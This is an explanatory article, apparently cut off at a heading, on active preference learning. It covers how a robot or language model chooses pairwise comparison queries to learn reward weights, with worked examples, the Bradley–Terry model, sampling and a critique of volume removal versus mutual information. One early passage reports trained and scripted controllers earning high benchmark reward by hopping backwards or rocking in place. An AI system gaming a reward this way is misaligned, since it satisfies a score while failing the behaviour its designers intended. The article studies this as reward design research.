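# Active preference learning: choosing which comparisons to ask a person in order to learn reward weights

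## What is being learned, and why by asking people to compare two options?

Active preference learning is a way for a machine to learn what a person wants, in the form of a reward function, by showing them pairs of possible behaviours and asking which they prefer. It is called "active" because the machine uses the answers so far to choose the pair whose answer should teach it most, rather than following a fixed list or drawing pairs at random. Robotics researchers developed much of the method for robot arms and self-driving cars, and others have since applied it to medicine and to training language models.

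A reward function is a rule that scores the behaviour of an agent (any system that chooses actions, such as a robot), with higher scores for better behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by practice to collect as much total reward as it can. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) gives the example of a robot reaching for an object on a desk, which might receive positive reward for getting close to the object and negative reward for hitting something on the way. If the reward function leaves out something a person cares about, the agent has no reason to respect it.

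Experts often make mistakes when they write reward functions by hand, even for toy problems. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 reinforcement learning practitioners to write a reward function for an agent on a small grid. The agent should keep its hunger sated but can eat only when it is not thirsty. 53% of the practitioners wrote reward functions for which the best possible behaviour differed significantly from what they had intended. They tended to score each situation by how good it looked on its own, but the learning algorithm adds up the scores over time. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error.

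Language models can now write reward code and revise it after each round of training, and their rewards often beat human-written ones on benchmark scores. That helps only if the benchmark measures the right thing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, examined the rewards for walking and crawling in a standard benchmark for humanoid robots. Simple scripted controllers earned high reward by hopping while facing backwards or by rocking in place. Nine of 67 trained controllers also scored above 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both authors of the paper, though hopping backwards is easy to tell from walking.

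A designer also designs a reward with particular situations in mind, and the agent will meet others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of new types of terrain, where a reward that worked in training can produce behaviour nobody wanted.

Some hand-written rewards contain all the right considerations but get their relative importance wrong. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call this misweighting. Their example is a traffic system that should balance commuting time against acceleration, a proxy for carbon emissions. Misweighting is not always harmful, since penalising acceleration too lightly did not lower the true reward in their tests. But much of the work of designing a reward goes into setting the weights. Most of the machine-written rewards in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*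 were weighted sums, and later rounds of revision mainly adjusted the coefficients.

### Why not simply show the robot?

In inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates the task and the machine works out which reward function would explain the demonstration. This works when people can demonstrate well, but often they can't. A robot arm with seven joints is awkward to steer by remote control, and few people could safely demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre. The driving problem was one of the cases that led Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues to look for another method in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017).

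Even a skilled person's demonstrations can mislead a robot. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, found that people tend to want an autonomous car to drive more defensively than they do, so a car that copied their driving would not drive the way they want. People also don't pay attention to everything that matters while demonstrating. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe a user who teaches a robot to carry a mug of coffee and is careful around the laptop on the table, but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to a person. A robot that took those demonstrations at face value would wrongly learn that the mug's distance from people matters little.

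*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) points out that people cannot reliably give a robot's movement a numerical score, such as a mark out of ten. Most people can, however, watch two movements and say which they liked better.

Answering comparison questions takes less physical effort than guiding a robot arm by hand, though the evidence is limited. Merker and colleagues compared 12 people who answered comparison questions with a separate group of 12 who guided a robot arm. On a standard workload questionnaire, the first group rated physical demand at 3.8 on average and the second at 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 for the first group and 24.2 for the second, but this difference was not statistically significant, and it was smaller still when physical demand was left out. With groups this small, it is unclear whether comparisons are also less mentally tiring.

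### The cup-carrying robot

A robot might have to carry a full cup across a room where someone is standing. Each way of doing this is a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states (where the robot and the objects around it are) and actions (the commands to its motors). The person answering questions sees a trajectory as a short clip or a live demonstration.

Two features of a trajectory matter in this example, how slowly the robot moves and how much distance it keeps from the person. We write these features together as Φ and let each run from 0 to 1, so a trajectory with Φ = (0.9, 0.2) is slow and passes close to the person. The reward weights, written w, are two numbers for how much slowness and distance matter to this person. The reward is the weighted sum w·Φ, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. The robot can measure the features but has to learn the weights.

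Doubling both weights would never change which of two trajectories has the higher reward, so only their relative size affects the ranking. The example therefore takes both weights to be zero or more and makes them sum to 1. A query, Q, is a pair of trajectories that the robot shows to the person, who picks the better one. Here is one query, with the rewards under two of the many possible sets of weights:

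| Trajectory | Slowness | Distance | Reward if w = (0.7, 0.3) | Reward if w = (0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow, passes close | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| B: fast, keeps clear | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Someone who mainly cares about spills should choose A, and someone who mainly dislikes a robot brushing past them should choose B. The choice therefore gives information about the person's weights, even though they never state them and may not know them.

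Real tasks have more features. The coffee task that Merker and colleagues simulated has four that matter: distance from a laptop, height above the table, distance from a person, and how upright the cup stays. It also includes four irrelevant objects that the robot has to learn to ignore. The weighted sum is a strong assumption, since it requires that somebody has listed the right features and that they combine by addition. Some later versions of the method use more flexible reward functions instead.

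### How much one answer can carry

The drawback of comparisons is how little each one reveals. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, makes this exact. For an event with two outcomes, one of which has probability p, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin has p = 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has an entropy of about 0.29 bits. An observer learns almost nothing from most tosses of that coin, and tails, though surprising, comes up too rarely to raise the average much. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0.

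The answer to a query has two possible outcomes, so it can carry at most 1 bit on average. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) gives this limit as the reason comparisons use data inefficiently. If the robot can already predict the answer with 95% confidence, the maximum drops to 0.29 bits. Identifying the right setting of the weights among 1,024 equally likely ones takes 10 bits, so the robot would need at least ten answers on average, even with perfect questions and a person who makes no mistakes. A demonstration gives much more information because, as Bıyık notes, it supplies an action for every state along the way.

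A person will answer only a few questions, so careless choices quickly waste them. Merker and colleagues drew their simulated queries from a training set of 30,000 trajectories, which makes about 450 million possible pairs, while their human participants answered ten questions per task. Many of those pairs would have been nearly useless, either because anyone would give the same answer or because the two clips look so alike that the person could only guess. The second kind is easy to overlook because the answer is as unpredictable as possible, yet it reveals nothing about the weights.

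### The loop

Before the first question the robot needs some starting opinion about the weights. This is the prior, a probability distribution that states how plausible each possible setting is before any answers come in. With nothing to go on, the cup-carrying robot could treat every split between slowness and distance as equally likely. After an answer, it raises the probability of the weights that would have made that answer likely and lowers the probability of the rest. The result is the posterior, which then serves as the prior for the next question. The method goes round like this:

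1. The robot holds a probability distribution over the reward weights.
2. It scores candidate queries and chooses the best. The usual score today is mutual information, the expected fall in entropy about the weights from one answer. An earlier one, volume removal, prefers the query expected to rule out the largest share of the possible weights.
3. The person watches the two trajectories and picks one.
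4. The robot updates its distribution, using an answer model, which is the assumed probability of each answer given the weights.
5. It returns to step 2, or stops because the budget has run out or another answer would not be worth the person's time.

Suppose the person sees A and B from the table and picks B. If people never made mistakes, the robot could discard every split that gives distance a weight below 0.5. It might next show a pair with features (0.9, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). The second has the higher reward only if distance has a weight above 0.75, so either answer halves the remaining range. After two questions, the possible weights span a quarter of the original range from 0 to 1. Real people do make mistakes, so a real system makes the disfavoured weights less probable instead of ruling them out, which allows later answers to correct an early mistake.

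The starting distribution need not be even. Merker and colleagues begin with demonstrations and keep what these show about the features the person handled carefully, but have the robot start with no information about the features the person neglected. Most of the questions are then about the neglected features. After the questions, the robot can estimate the weights by averaging its posterior and look for the trajectory with the highest reward under them.

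### Where the method came from

The statistical idea behind active preference learning is much older than its use in robotics. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring an experiment by the information it is expected to provide, and the field of Bayesian experimental design developed around choosing experiments on similar grounds. Asking a person to compare two options is a very small experiment, so the same approach applies. Preference elicitation, the study of how to learn what people value by questioning them, had a similar problem because interviews are short and the interviewer has to choose what to ask. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) traces its mutual-information criterion for preference queries to a 2011 paper by Houlsby and colleagues.

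Most of the later literature builds on robotics work that began in 2017, when Sadigh and colleagues had a system construct its own pairs of driving trajectories and choose among them by volume removal. In their simulations, the system reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not select their questions. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) replaced volume removal with mutual information, partly because volume removal could select questions that people found very hard to answer. Since then, researchers have used the approach with home robots and lower-body exoskeletons. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) applies it to clinicians, who compare pairs of patient outcomes one at a time until they reach a limit set by their available hours.

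AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, has the same shortage on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to their choices and then train the language model against it. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that the standard practice is to pick pairs at random, and that picking them adaptively works better when human effort is limited. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the choice of pairs as sequential experimental design under a limited annotation budget.

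Choosing comparisons well may greatly reduce how many people need to answer. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, used fewer than 20,000 choices to match the performance of a conventional system trained on 200,000. Better choice of pairs accounts for only part of this reduction, since the method also updated the models continuously and changed the training signal. The choices were simulated by a reward model built on a larger language model and trained on real human feedback, so the size of the gain with actual people is still unknown.

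The choice of questions affects what the robot can learn, as well as how much effort the person spends. Sadigh and colleagues observed that the learned reward function depends strongly on which environments and trajectories the system encountered in training. If the two clips in every pair kept the cup-carrying robot equally far from the person, the answers would reveal nothing about the weight on distance, however many the person gave. The robot would keep relying on its prior for that weight, and the person would have no particular reason to suspect this after answering every question honestly.

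## How do a person's answers become reward weights?

To learn weights from a person's answers, the robot needs an answer model. The usual choice is one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let ΔΦ stand for the features of the first trajectory minus the features of the second. The chance that the person picks the first trajectory is then

P(first | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·ΔΦ)).

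Here w·ΔΦ is the difference in reward between the two trajectories. When it is zero, the person has a 0.5 chance of choosing the first trajectory. That chance rises towards 1 as the first trajectory's reward increases relative to the second's, and falls towards 0 as it decreases. Many papers write the same model as exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂)), where R₁ and R₂ are the two rewards. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(βR₁) gives the formula above.

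The rationality parameter β sets how steeply the probability of picking an option rises with its reward advantage. At β = 0 the person answers at random, and as β grows without limit, the chance that they pick the lower-reward option falls to zero. In the cup-carrying example, the slow trajectory that passes close to the person has 0.24 more reward than the fast one that keeps clear, for someone with weights (0.7, 0.3). The model predicts that this person will pick the slow trajectory with 67% probability if β is 3 and 92% if β is 10.

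Under this model, people make more mistakes on close calls than on obvious ones, which seems right. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that neuroscience and psychology also support the model. It is still a simplification, and its basic form does not account for a person who finds the two options about equal.

A single β also assumes that the person weighs every feature with the same care. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β. When their robot asks the person to concentrate on certain features, it sets β to zero for all the others, so it interprets the answer using only the features it named. This is efficient if people follow the instruction, but if they don't, the robot will attribute their choice to the wrong feature, such as distance when they chose based on speed.

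### Why the weights need a fixed scale

β and w appear in the formula only as a product. Doubling every weight and halving β leaves every probability as it was, so no number of answers could distinguish a person with strong preferences who answers carelessly from one with mild preferences who answers carefully. The robot has to fix one of the two scales by convention. Most systems choose β in advance and limit the length of w, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, to at most 1.

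The effect of β therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. Scaling the weights (0.7, 0.3) to length 1 gives about (0.92, 0.39), which ranks all trajectories the same way but raises the 67% chance above to 72%. This matters when comparing results across tasks, because the same β can make a simulated person's answers nearly random in one task and nearly perfect in another. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) handles this by rescaling each task's true reward until the average probability from the Bradley–Terry model is 0.9.

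Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, justify limiting the length of w to at most 1 by pointing out that w and any positive multiple of w produce the same preferences. That is true of a person who never errs, but under the Bradley–Terry model with β fixed, halving the length of w has the same effect on the predicted answers as halving β. *CRED* (2026), a recent system with the same linear reward, gives uniqueness as the reason for the limit, but the limit still allows many weights that rank all trajectories identically. This makes little practical difference when there are many features, because most of the allowed weights are then close to the maximum length. With eight features, 57% of them by volume have a length above 0.9.

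### Combining a series of answers

Bayes' rule combines the answer model with the prior. After n queries Q₁ to Qₙ with answers q₁ to qₙ,

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × P(q₁ | Q₁, w) × … × P(qₙ | Qₙ, w).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the robot computes the right-hand side for every w and then rescales the results to sum to 1. The rule assumes that each answer depends only on the person's weights and the current query. This assumption fails if the person's taste shifts as they watch more clips.

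Because the factors multiply, the order of the answers doesn't matter, and the robot can update after each one without revisiting the earlier ones. It also doesn't need to correct for having chosen its own questions, because each choice depended only on earlier answers, which are already in the formula.

The same rule also works for richer answers, such as rankings. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) asked simulated people to rank several trajectories at once. Their model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks the best of all the options, then the best of those left, and so on. In a driving task and a lunar landing task, the robot learned as much from rankings of three trajectories as from choices of a favourite out of five.

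The Bradley–Terry model also makes the log-likelihood of the answers concave in w, meaning that it never curves upwards. Taking logarithms turns the posterior's product into a sum, with one term for the prior and one for each answer. If the person picked the first trajectory, the answer's term is −log(1 + exp(−t)), where t = β w·ΔΦ. If they picked the second, t changes sign. The second derivative of this term with respect to t is −p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the answer the person gave. This is never positive, so the term is concave in t. Because t is linear in w, the term is concave in w too, and so is any sum of such terms.

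If the prior is also log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is concave, the posterior can't have two separate peaks, because its logarithm would have to curve upwards in the dip between them. A simple uphill search therefore reaches the top from any starting point. The two common choices of prior are both log-concave: a uniform distribution over all weights of length at most 1, and a Gaussian (the bell curve extended to several dimensions). Sadigh and colleagues also used a log-concave distribution in their 2017 method.

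The peak may still be a flat ridge. If no query has varied the distance from the person, a uniform prior leaves many values of the weight on that distance equally probable. The argument for a single peak also depends on the weight vector's length being *at most* 1. If a person sees the same pair twice and changes their answer, the most probable weights are those that give the two trajectories equal reward. With two features, these weights lie on a straight line through the centre of a disc. If the length had to be exactly 1, only the two ends of that line would remain, as separate peaks with opposite weights.

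### One update by hand

Suppose the cup-carrying robot considers only three settings of the weights. Under A = (1, 0), only slowness matters to the person; under B = (0, 1), only distance matters; and under C = (0.71, 0.71), both matter equally. The robot initially treats all three as equally likely and assumes β = 3. It shows the person a very slow trajectory that passes close to them, then a very fast one that stays far away, so ΔΦ = (1, −1). The person picks the slow one.

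| Weights | Prior | w·ΔΦ | Chance of this answer | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.318 | 0.64 |
| B = (0, 1) | 0.33 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.03 |
| C = (0.71, 0.71) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.33 |

The products sum to 0.50, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. One answer has nearly eliminated B. C's probability stays the same because its chance of producing this answer equals the average over the three candidates.

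Averaging the candidates by their posterior probabilities gives mean weights of about (0.87, 0.27). The robot can use these weights to choose the behaviour with the highest expected reward, even though no candidate has them. This works because the reward is linear in w, so the expected reward of any trajectory is the mean weights multiplied by its features. The mean doesn't show how much uncertainty remains, so the robot keeps the whole distribution for choosing the next question.

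Now suppose the robot repeats the query and the person picks the fast trajectory this time. Someone with weights A or B would give these two answers in this order less than 5% of the time, while someone with weights C would do so 25% of the time. The posterior for C therefore rises to 0.73. The contradictory answers are informative because, under this model, people contradict themselves most often when they value the two options equally.

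Early systems used a rougher update. Palan and colleagues, who credit it to Sadigh and colleagues, replace the Bradley–Terry probability with min(1, exp(t)), where t is positive for weights that agree with the answer and negative for weights that disagree. Bıyık and Sadigh use the same formula to speed up their computation. It stays log-concave and is close to the original when t is far from zero, but quite different when t is near zero. In the example it assigns 1 to both A and C and 0.05 to B, so the posterior becomes 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, with mean weights of (0.83, 0.37). The update penalises weights that disagree with an answer, but it does not distinguish weights that made the answer very likely from weights that made it about 50% likely.

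### When there are too many weights to list

Real systems can't list every setting of the weights. A grid with ten values for each of eight features has 100 million points, and the robot would have to recompute all of them after each answer. Most systems instead draw a sample of a few hundred or a few thousand weights that are spread out as the posterior is. The standard way to do this is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk that spends more time where the posterior is higher:

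1. Start at any allowed w and compute its score, which is the prior multiplied by the probabilities of all the answers so far.
2. Propose a new w a small random step away.
3. If the proposal is longer than 1, reject it. Otherwise divide its score by the score of the current w.
4. If this ratio is 1 or more, move to the proposal. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay put and count the current w again.
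5. Repeat many times, discard the early part of the walk, which still depends on the starting point, and keep a sample of the rest.

In the three-candidate example, after the first answer, if the walk is at C and proposes A, it always moves, because A's score is 1.9 times C's. If it proposes B, it moves only 9% of the time. Over a long walk that proposes the other two candidates equally often, the shares of time spent at A, B and C approach 0.64, 0.03 and 0.33. The algorithm never needs the total that the hand calculation divided by, because it cancels in the ratio. With many features, that total would be very difficult to compute.

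Bıyık and Sadigh, like *CRED*, use an adaptive version, which adjusts its steps to the shape of the distribution. The robot can average over its samples to estimate the mean weights or the predicted chance of any answer. Neighbouring steps of the walk are similar, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent draws.

Approximating the posterior with a Gaussian takes less computation, because a Gaussian needs only a mean and a covariance matrix (a table of how widely each weight varies and how the weights vary together). The Laplace approximation, which *DT-PBO* (2025) describes for a more flexible kind of reward, centres the Gaussian on the posterior's peak and matches the curvature there. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each answer adds β² p(1 − p) ΔΦ ΔΦᵀ to the inverse of the covariance matrix, with p calculated at the peak. An answer therefore narrows the Gaussian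 only along the direction in which the two trajectories differed.

How much accuracy this approximation loses depends on what the robot does with the result. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) compared several approximations on 30 noisy simulated preferences, again with flexible rewards. Laplace took less computation than expectation propagation, a more accurate way of fitting a Gaussian, and sampling took the most. The simulated robot had to decide whether to act or defer to a human, and its decisions differed little between the three. When it kept only the single most probable reward function, it never deferred. For choosing questions, a Gaussian probably does worst in the early rounds. After one answer from a reliable person, a uniform prior over a disc becomes something like half a disc, which doesn't look much like a bell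 curve.

Merker and colleagues combine the two approaches by drawing Metropolis–Hastings samples and then fitting a Gaussian to them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) updates a Gaussian after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a method from tracking and navigation, so that the same kind of update works for neural network rewards.

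### Starting from demonstrations

The first few comparisons are usually the least efficient, because the robot knows so little that it has to search the whole range of weights. One demonstration can narrow the range before the first question. Palan and colleagues assume that the probability of a demonstration with features Φ is proportional to exp(β_D w·Φ), where β_D describes how well the person demonstrates. It is separate from the β for answers because many people choose between movements more reliably than they can steer a robot arm. The starting distribution becomes

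start(w) ∝ prior(w) × exp(β_D w·(sum of the demonstrations' features)).

If someone shows the cup-carrying robot a slow trajectory with features (0.9, 0.2), and β_D is 1, the three candidates A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.42, 0.21 and 0.37 instead of a third each. In their later journal article on the same method, Bıyık and colleagues give demonstrations much less weight, with a default β_D of 0.02, while their formula for answers amounts to a β of 1.

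Both papers leave out the denominator needed for a full probability, which is the sum of exp(β_D w·Φ) over every trajectory the person could have shown. That sum also depends on w. Without it, the robot treats a high value of any feature as a sign that the person likes that feature, even if the value is the same in every possible trajectory.

The shortcut still worked well in simulation. Palan and colleagues set true weights by hand for three tasks and had a planning program produce demonstrations from them. The simulated person then answered 25 queries, which the robot chose by volume removal, and the researchers ran each condition eight times. With one demonstration, ten queries brought the robot as close to the true weights as these numbers of queries did without any:

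| Task | Queries needed after one demonstration | Queries needed with no demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Lunar landing | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

Three demonstrations were better than one for lunar landing and, early on, for driving, but worse than one for the robot arm. According to the paper, good demonstrations are harder to produce with the arm, so adding more of them made the robot confident about the wrong weights. The missing sum may also have contributed, since without it even flawless demonstrations can shift the starting distribution away from the true weights.

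The same researchers also tested the method with 15 people and a physical robot arm. Each person trained the robot twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants judged that the robot did the task better after training with comparisons, and they preferred that way of training (p = 0.02 for both). They did not find it significantly easier, and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each query. Many of the robots trained only on demonstrations did not try to reach the goal, because they had learned too large a weight on avoiding an obstacle. The study shows that adding comparisons to one demonstration works better than using demonstrations alone. No one trained the robot with comparisons alone, so the evidence that starting with a demonstration reduces the number of questions needed comes from the simulations.

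Bıyık and colleagues argue that a robot that chooses questions by mutual information should collect demonstrations first. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but the robot can choose better questions once it has seen one. For a single question, the argument holds exactly, because the best question given the demonstration is at least as good as one chosen without it. The argument is weaker for a series of questions, because picking the best next question each time may not produce the best series.

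When a demonstration misleads the robot about features that the person neglected, the robot uses its first questions to correct the error. The starting distribution is Gaussian, so Merker and colleagues can easily adjust it. For the neglected features, they set the inverse covariance to zero, which makes the distribution flat. For features that a language model judges irrelevant to the task, they concentrate the distribution near zero. In simulation, this performed up to 30.8% better than starting from the unadjusted distribution when the robot could ask only a few questions. The adjustment depends on correctly identifying which features are neglected and which are irrelevant.

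### Comparing learned weights with true ones

In simulations the researchers know the true weights, so they can measure how close the robot has come. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, averaged over the posterior:

score = average of (w·w_true) / (‖w‖ ‖w_true‖),

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. A score of 1 means that all the probability lies in exactly the right direction, 0 is what weights at right angles to the truth would get, and −1 means the opposite direction. If A is the truth in the worked example, the score is 0.57 before the first answer and 0.87 after it. The mean weights alone would score 0.96. The averaged score is lower because it also counts the probability still on B and C.

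The score doesn't depend on the length of the weight vector, so it can't show whether the robot has estimated the person's reliability correctly. It does depend on the units of the features. Suppose the true weights are (0.71, 0.71) and the robot has learned (0.71, 0), so distance has no effect on its choices. Its score is 0.71. If the designer had measured distance on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the same true preferences would have weights (0.71, 0.071), and the same robot would score 0.995. A uniform prior over the weights also depends on the units, so designers should put features on comparable scales before learning starts.

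A high cosine doesn't guarantee the right behaviour either. True weights of (0.66, 0.75) and learned weights of (0.75, 0.66) have a cosine of 0.99, but they rank the two trajectories in the worked example in opposite orders, though only by a small margin. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of only 0.8 but rank that pair in the same order. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) uses three other measures: whether the learned reward predicts the same answers as the true reward with the same probabilities, whether it ranks trajectories in the same order and by similar margins, and EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions directly but ignores differences that could not change the best behaviour. With real people there are no known true weights, so researchers have to check predictions on fresh queries or ask people whether the robot now does what they want.

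## Why choose the question with the highest mutual information?

The robot has to score each candidate query before the person answers, using only its current distribution over the weights and its answer model. Mutual information replaced volume removal as the usual score, and much of the case for the change rests on how volume removal fails.

### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues treated the possible weights as a region of space. If people never made mistakes, each answer would cut the region along a flat surface through its centre, and the robot would discard the weights on one side.

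When people sometimes make mistakes, an answer only shrinks the probability of each w. The robot multiplies each probability by P(q | Q, w), so the results add up to less than 1. Volume removal measures this shortfall before the robot rescales the probabilities. For the answer q, the shortfall is 1 minus the average of P(q | Q, w) over the current distribution.

The amount differs between the two answers, and the robot doesn't know which one it will get. Bıyık and Sadigh look at the answer that removes less, and choose the query for which even that amount is as large as possible. Bıyık and colleagues, in *Asking Easy Questions*, take the expected amount, weighting each answer by how likely the robot thinks it is. That likelihood is itself the average of P(q | Q, w), so the average appears twice and the score becomes

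volume removal = 1 − Σ_q (average over w of P(q | Q, w))².

For a pair of trajectories, let p̄ be the average probability that the person picks the first one. The score is 1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)², which simplifies to 2p̄(1 − p̄). It is 0 when the answer is certain (p̄ is 0 or 1) and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p̄ is 0.5. Bıyık and Sadigh's version equals the smaller of p̄ and 1 − p̄. Both scores increase as p̄ gets closer to 0.5, so they rank all pairs in the same order.

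A robot that uses volume removal asks the question whose answer it is least able to predict. This rules out questions that everyone would answer the same way. But an answer can be unpredictable either because the robot hasn't learned what the person wants or because the person has no reason to choose one option over the other.

### Why two identical clips get the top score

Bıyık and colleagues proved that no query scores higher than one that shows the person the same trajectory twice. The proof also covers queries with more than two options, so let K be the number of options:

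1. For any w, the probabilities of the K answers add up to 1. Their averages over w therefore add up to 1 as well.
2. If K numbers add up to 1, their squares add up to at least 1/K, and to exactly 1/K only when the numbers are all equal.
3. The score is 1 minus such a sum of squares, so it can never exceed 1 − 1/K.
4. If all the options are identical, every answer has probability 1/K whatever the weights are. The score is then exactly 1 − 1/K.

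For a pair, this maximum is 0.5.

The printed proof differs slightly from the score the robot computes from its samples, because it squares the probabilities before averaging them rather than after. The theorem holds either way, because step 2 also applies to the probabilities for each separate w.

The difference does matter for other queries. Suppose half of the plausible weights would make the person certain to pick the first trajectory, and the other half would make them certain to pick the second. This is the most useful comparison possible, because the answer rules out half of the weights with no risk of error. Squaring the averages gives this query 0.5, the same as two identical clips. Averaging the squares gives it 0, the lowest possible score. The paper describes the two queries as tied, which is true only when the averages are squared.

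The best possible question and a worthless one get the same score because the score depends only on the total probability left before rescaling. When the person picks one of two identical clips, the robot multiplies the probability of every w by 0.5. This halves the total, so the score counts half of the volume as removed. Rescaling then doubles every probability and restores the original distribution. The ideal question also halves the total, but it does so by setting the probability of half of the weights to zero and leaving the rest unchanged.

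Without the rescaling, ten identical pairs in a row would remove 99.9% of the volume, but the robot would learn nothing. Bıyık points out that mathematical guarantees about the volume removed are therefore weak evidence of how well the robot learns.

### Why volume removal still worked

Volume removal still worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that it works because the robot's search stops at local optima. A typical search starts from some pair of trajectories and adjusts the actions in small steps until the score stops rising. The local optimum where it stops is usually a pair of different trajectories, and the person's answer usually carries some information.

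The tied scores make this outcome even more likely. Every pair with p̄ = 0.5 gets the top score, and these pairs form a surface in the space of possible feature differences. The identical pair is only one point on that surface. A search that starts from two quite different trajectories will usually reach the surface at another point and stop there, because no other pair scores higher. The robot's question therefore depends largely on where the search began. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, reports the finding that volume removal is "ill-posed", meaning that it does not determine a single stable solution.

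A robot that picks from a fixed list of pairs has less protection against uninformative questions. Few pairs on the list will have p̄ at exactly 0.5, and pairs of nearly identical clips come closest, because a tiny difference in features puts the probability near 0.5 for every w. Take the three candidate weights from the cup-carrying example, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.71, 0.71), all equally likely, with β = 3. Under volume removal, a pair that differs by 0.01 on both features scores 0.4999, while a pair with ΔΦ = (1, −0.8), whose answer would carry 0.44 bits about the weights, scores only 0.496. The robot would therefore ask about the first pair, even though nobody could tell its two clips apart. In the user study that accompanied the proof, participants reported that they could not distinguish the options in several volume removal queries.

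The early systems may have had another safeguard against choosing identical clips. The proof requires the probabilities of the answers to add up to 1, but some early systems updated with the rough formula min(1, exp(t)), which does not satisfy this. For two identical clips t is 0, so the formula gives both answers the value 1 and no volume is removed. If the robot also used this formula to score queries under Bıyık and Sadigh's version of the criterion, the identical pair would score 0 and the pair with ΔΦ = (1, −1) would score 0.32.

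Letting the person answer "about equal" also helps. In Bıyık and colleagues' answer model for this option, with their usual setting, a person who sees two identical clips says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each clip 27% of the time. Because the three answers are not equally likely, the identical pair scores 0.64, which is below the maximum of 0.67 but still fairly high for a question whose answer provides no information.

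### Measuring what the robot expects to learn

Mutual information avoids the problem by comparing the robot's uncertainty before the question with its uncertainty after the rescaling. For a variable with many possible values, entropy is

H(w) = −Σ_w P(w) log₂ P(w),

which is the two-outcome formula extended to any number of outcomes. The mutual information between the weights and the answer is the entropy now, minus the entropy the robot expects to have after the answer:

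I = H(w) − Σ_q P(q | Q) H(w | q, Q).

Here P(q | Q) is the robot's own prediction of the answer, averaged over w as before.

The three equally likely candidates have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In the earlier hand calculation, with ΔΦ = (1, −1), choosing the slow trajectory changed their probabilities to 0.64, 0.03 and 0.33, which have an entropy of 1.10 bits. If the person picks the fast one, A and B swap probabilities and the entropy is again 1.10. The mutual information is therefore 1.58 − 1.10 = 0.48 bits. When the two clips are identical, the posterior equals the prior after either answer, so the mutual information is 0. Mutual information can never be negative, so by this measure the identical pair is the worst possible query, not the best.

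A single answer can leave the robot less certain than it was. Suppose the robot gives candidate A a probability of 0.95 and candidate B 0.05, and the person gives an answer that has a 5% chance under A and a 95% chance under B. The two candidates are now equally likely, and the entropy has risen from 0.29 bits to 1. The robot was probably overconfident, so the answer was useful even though it increased the uncertainty. Under the robot's model, the person gives this answer less than 10% of the time, and the other answer makes the robot almost certain of A. On average, the entropy falls by 0.17 bits.

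Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived this way of valuing an observation from Claude Shannon's work in communication theory. He was concerned with experiments meant to gain knowledge, not to reach a decision.

The alternative is to choose the question that should lead to the best decisions. As Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) explain in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, this requires knowing what the decisions will be and how bad each error would be. A robot that chooses questions by mutual information doesn't need to know either, which helps when it will use the same weights in many situations. The drawback is that mutual information counts all information about the weights equally, even information that wouldn't change what the robot does.

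### The same quantity, seen from the answer

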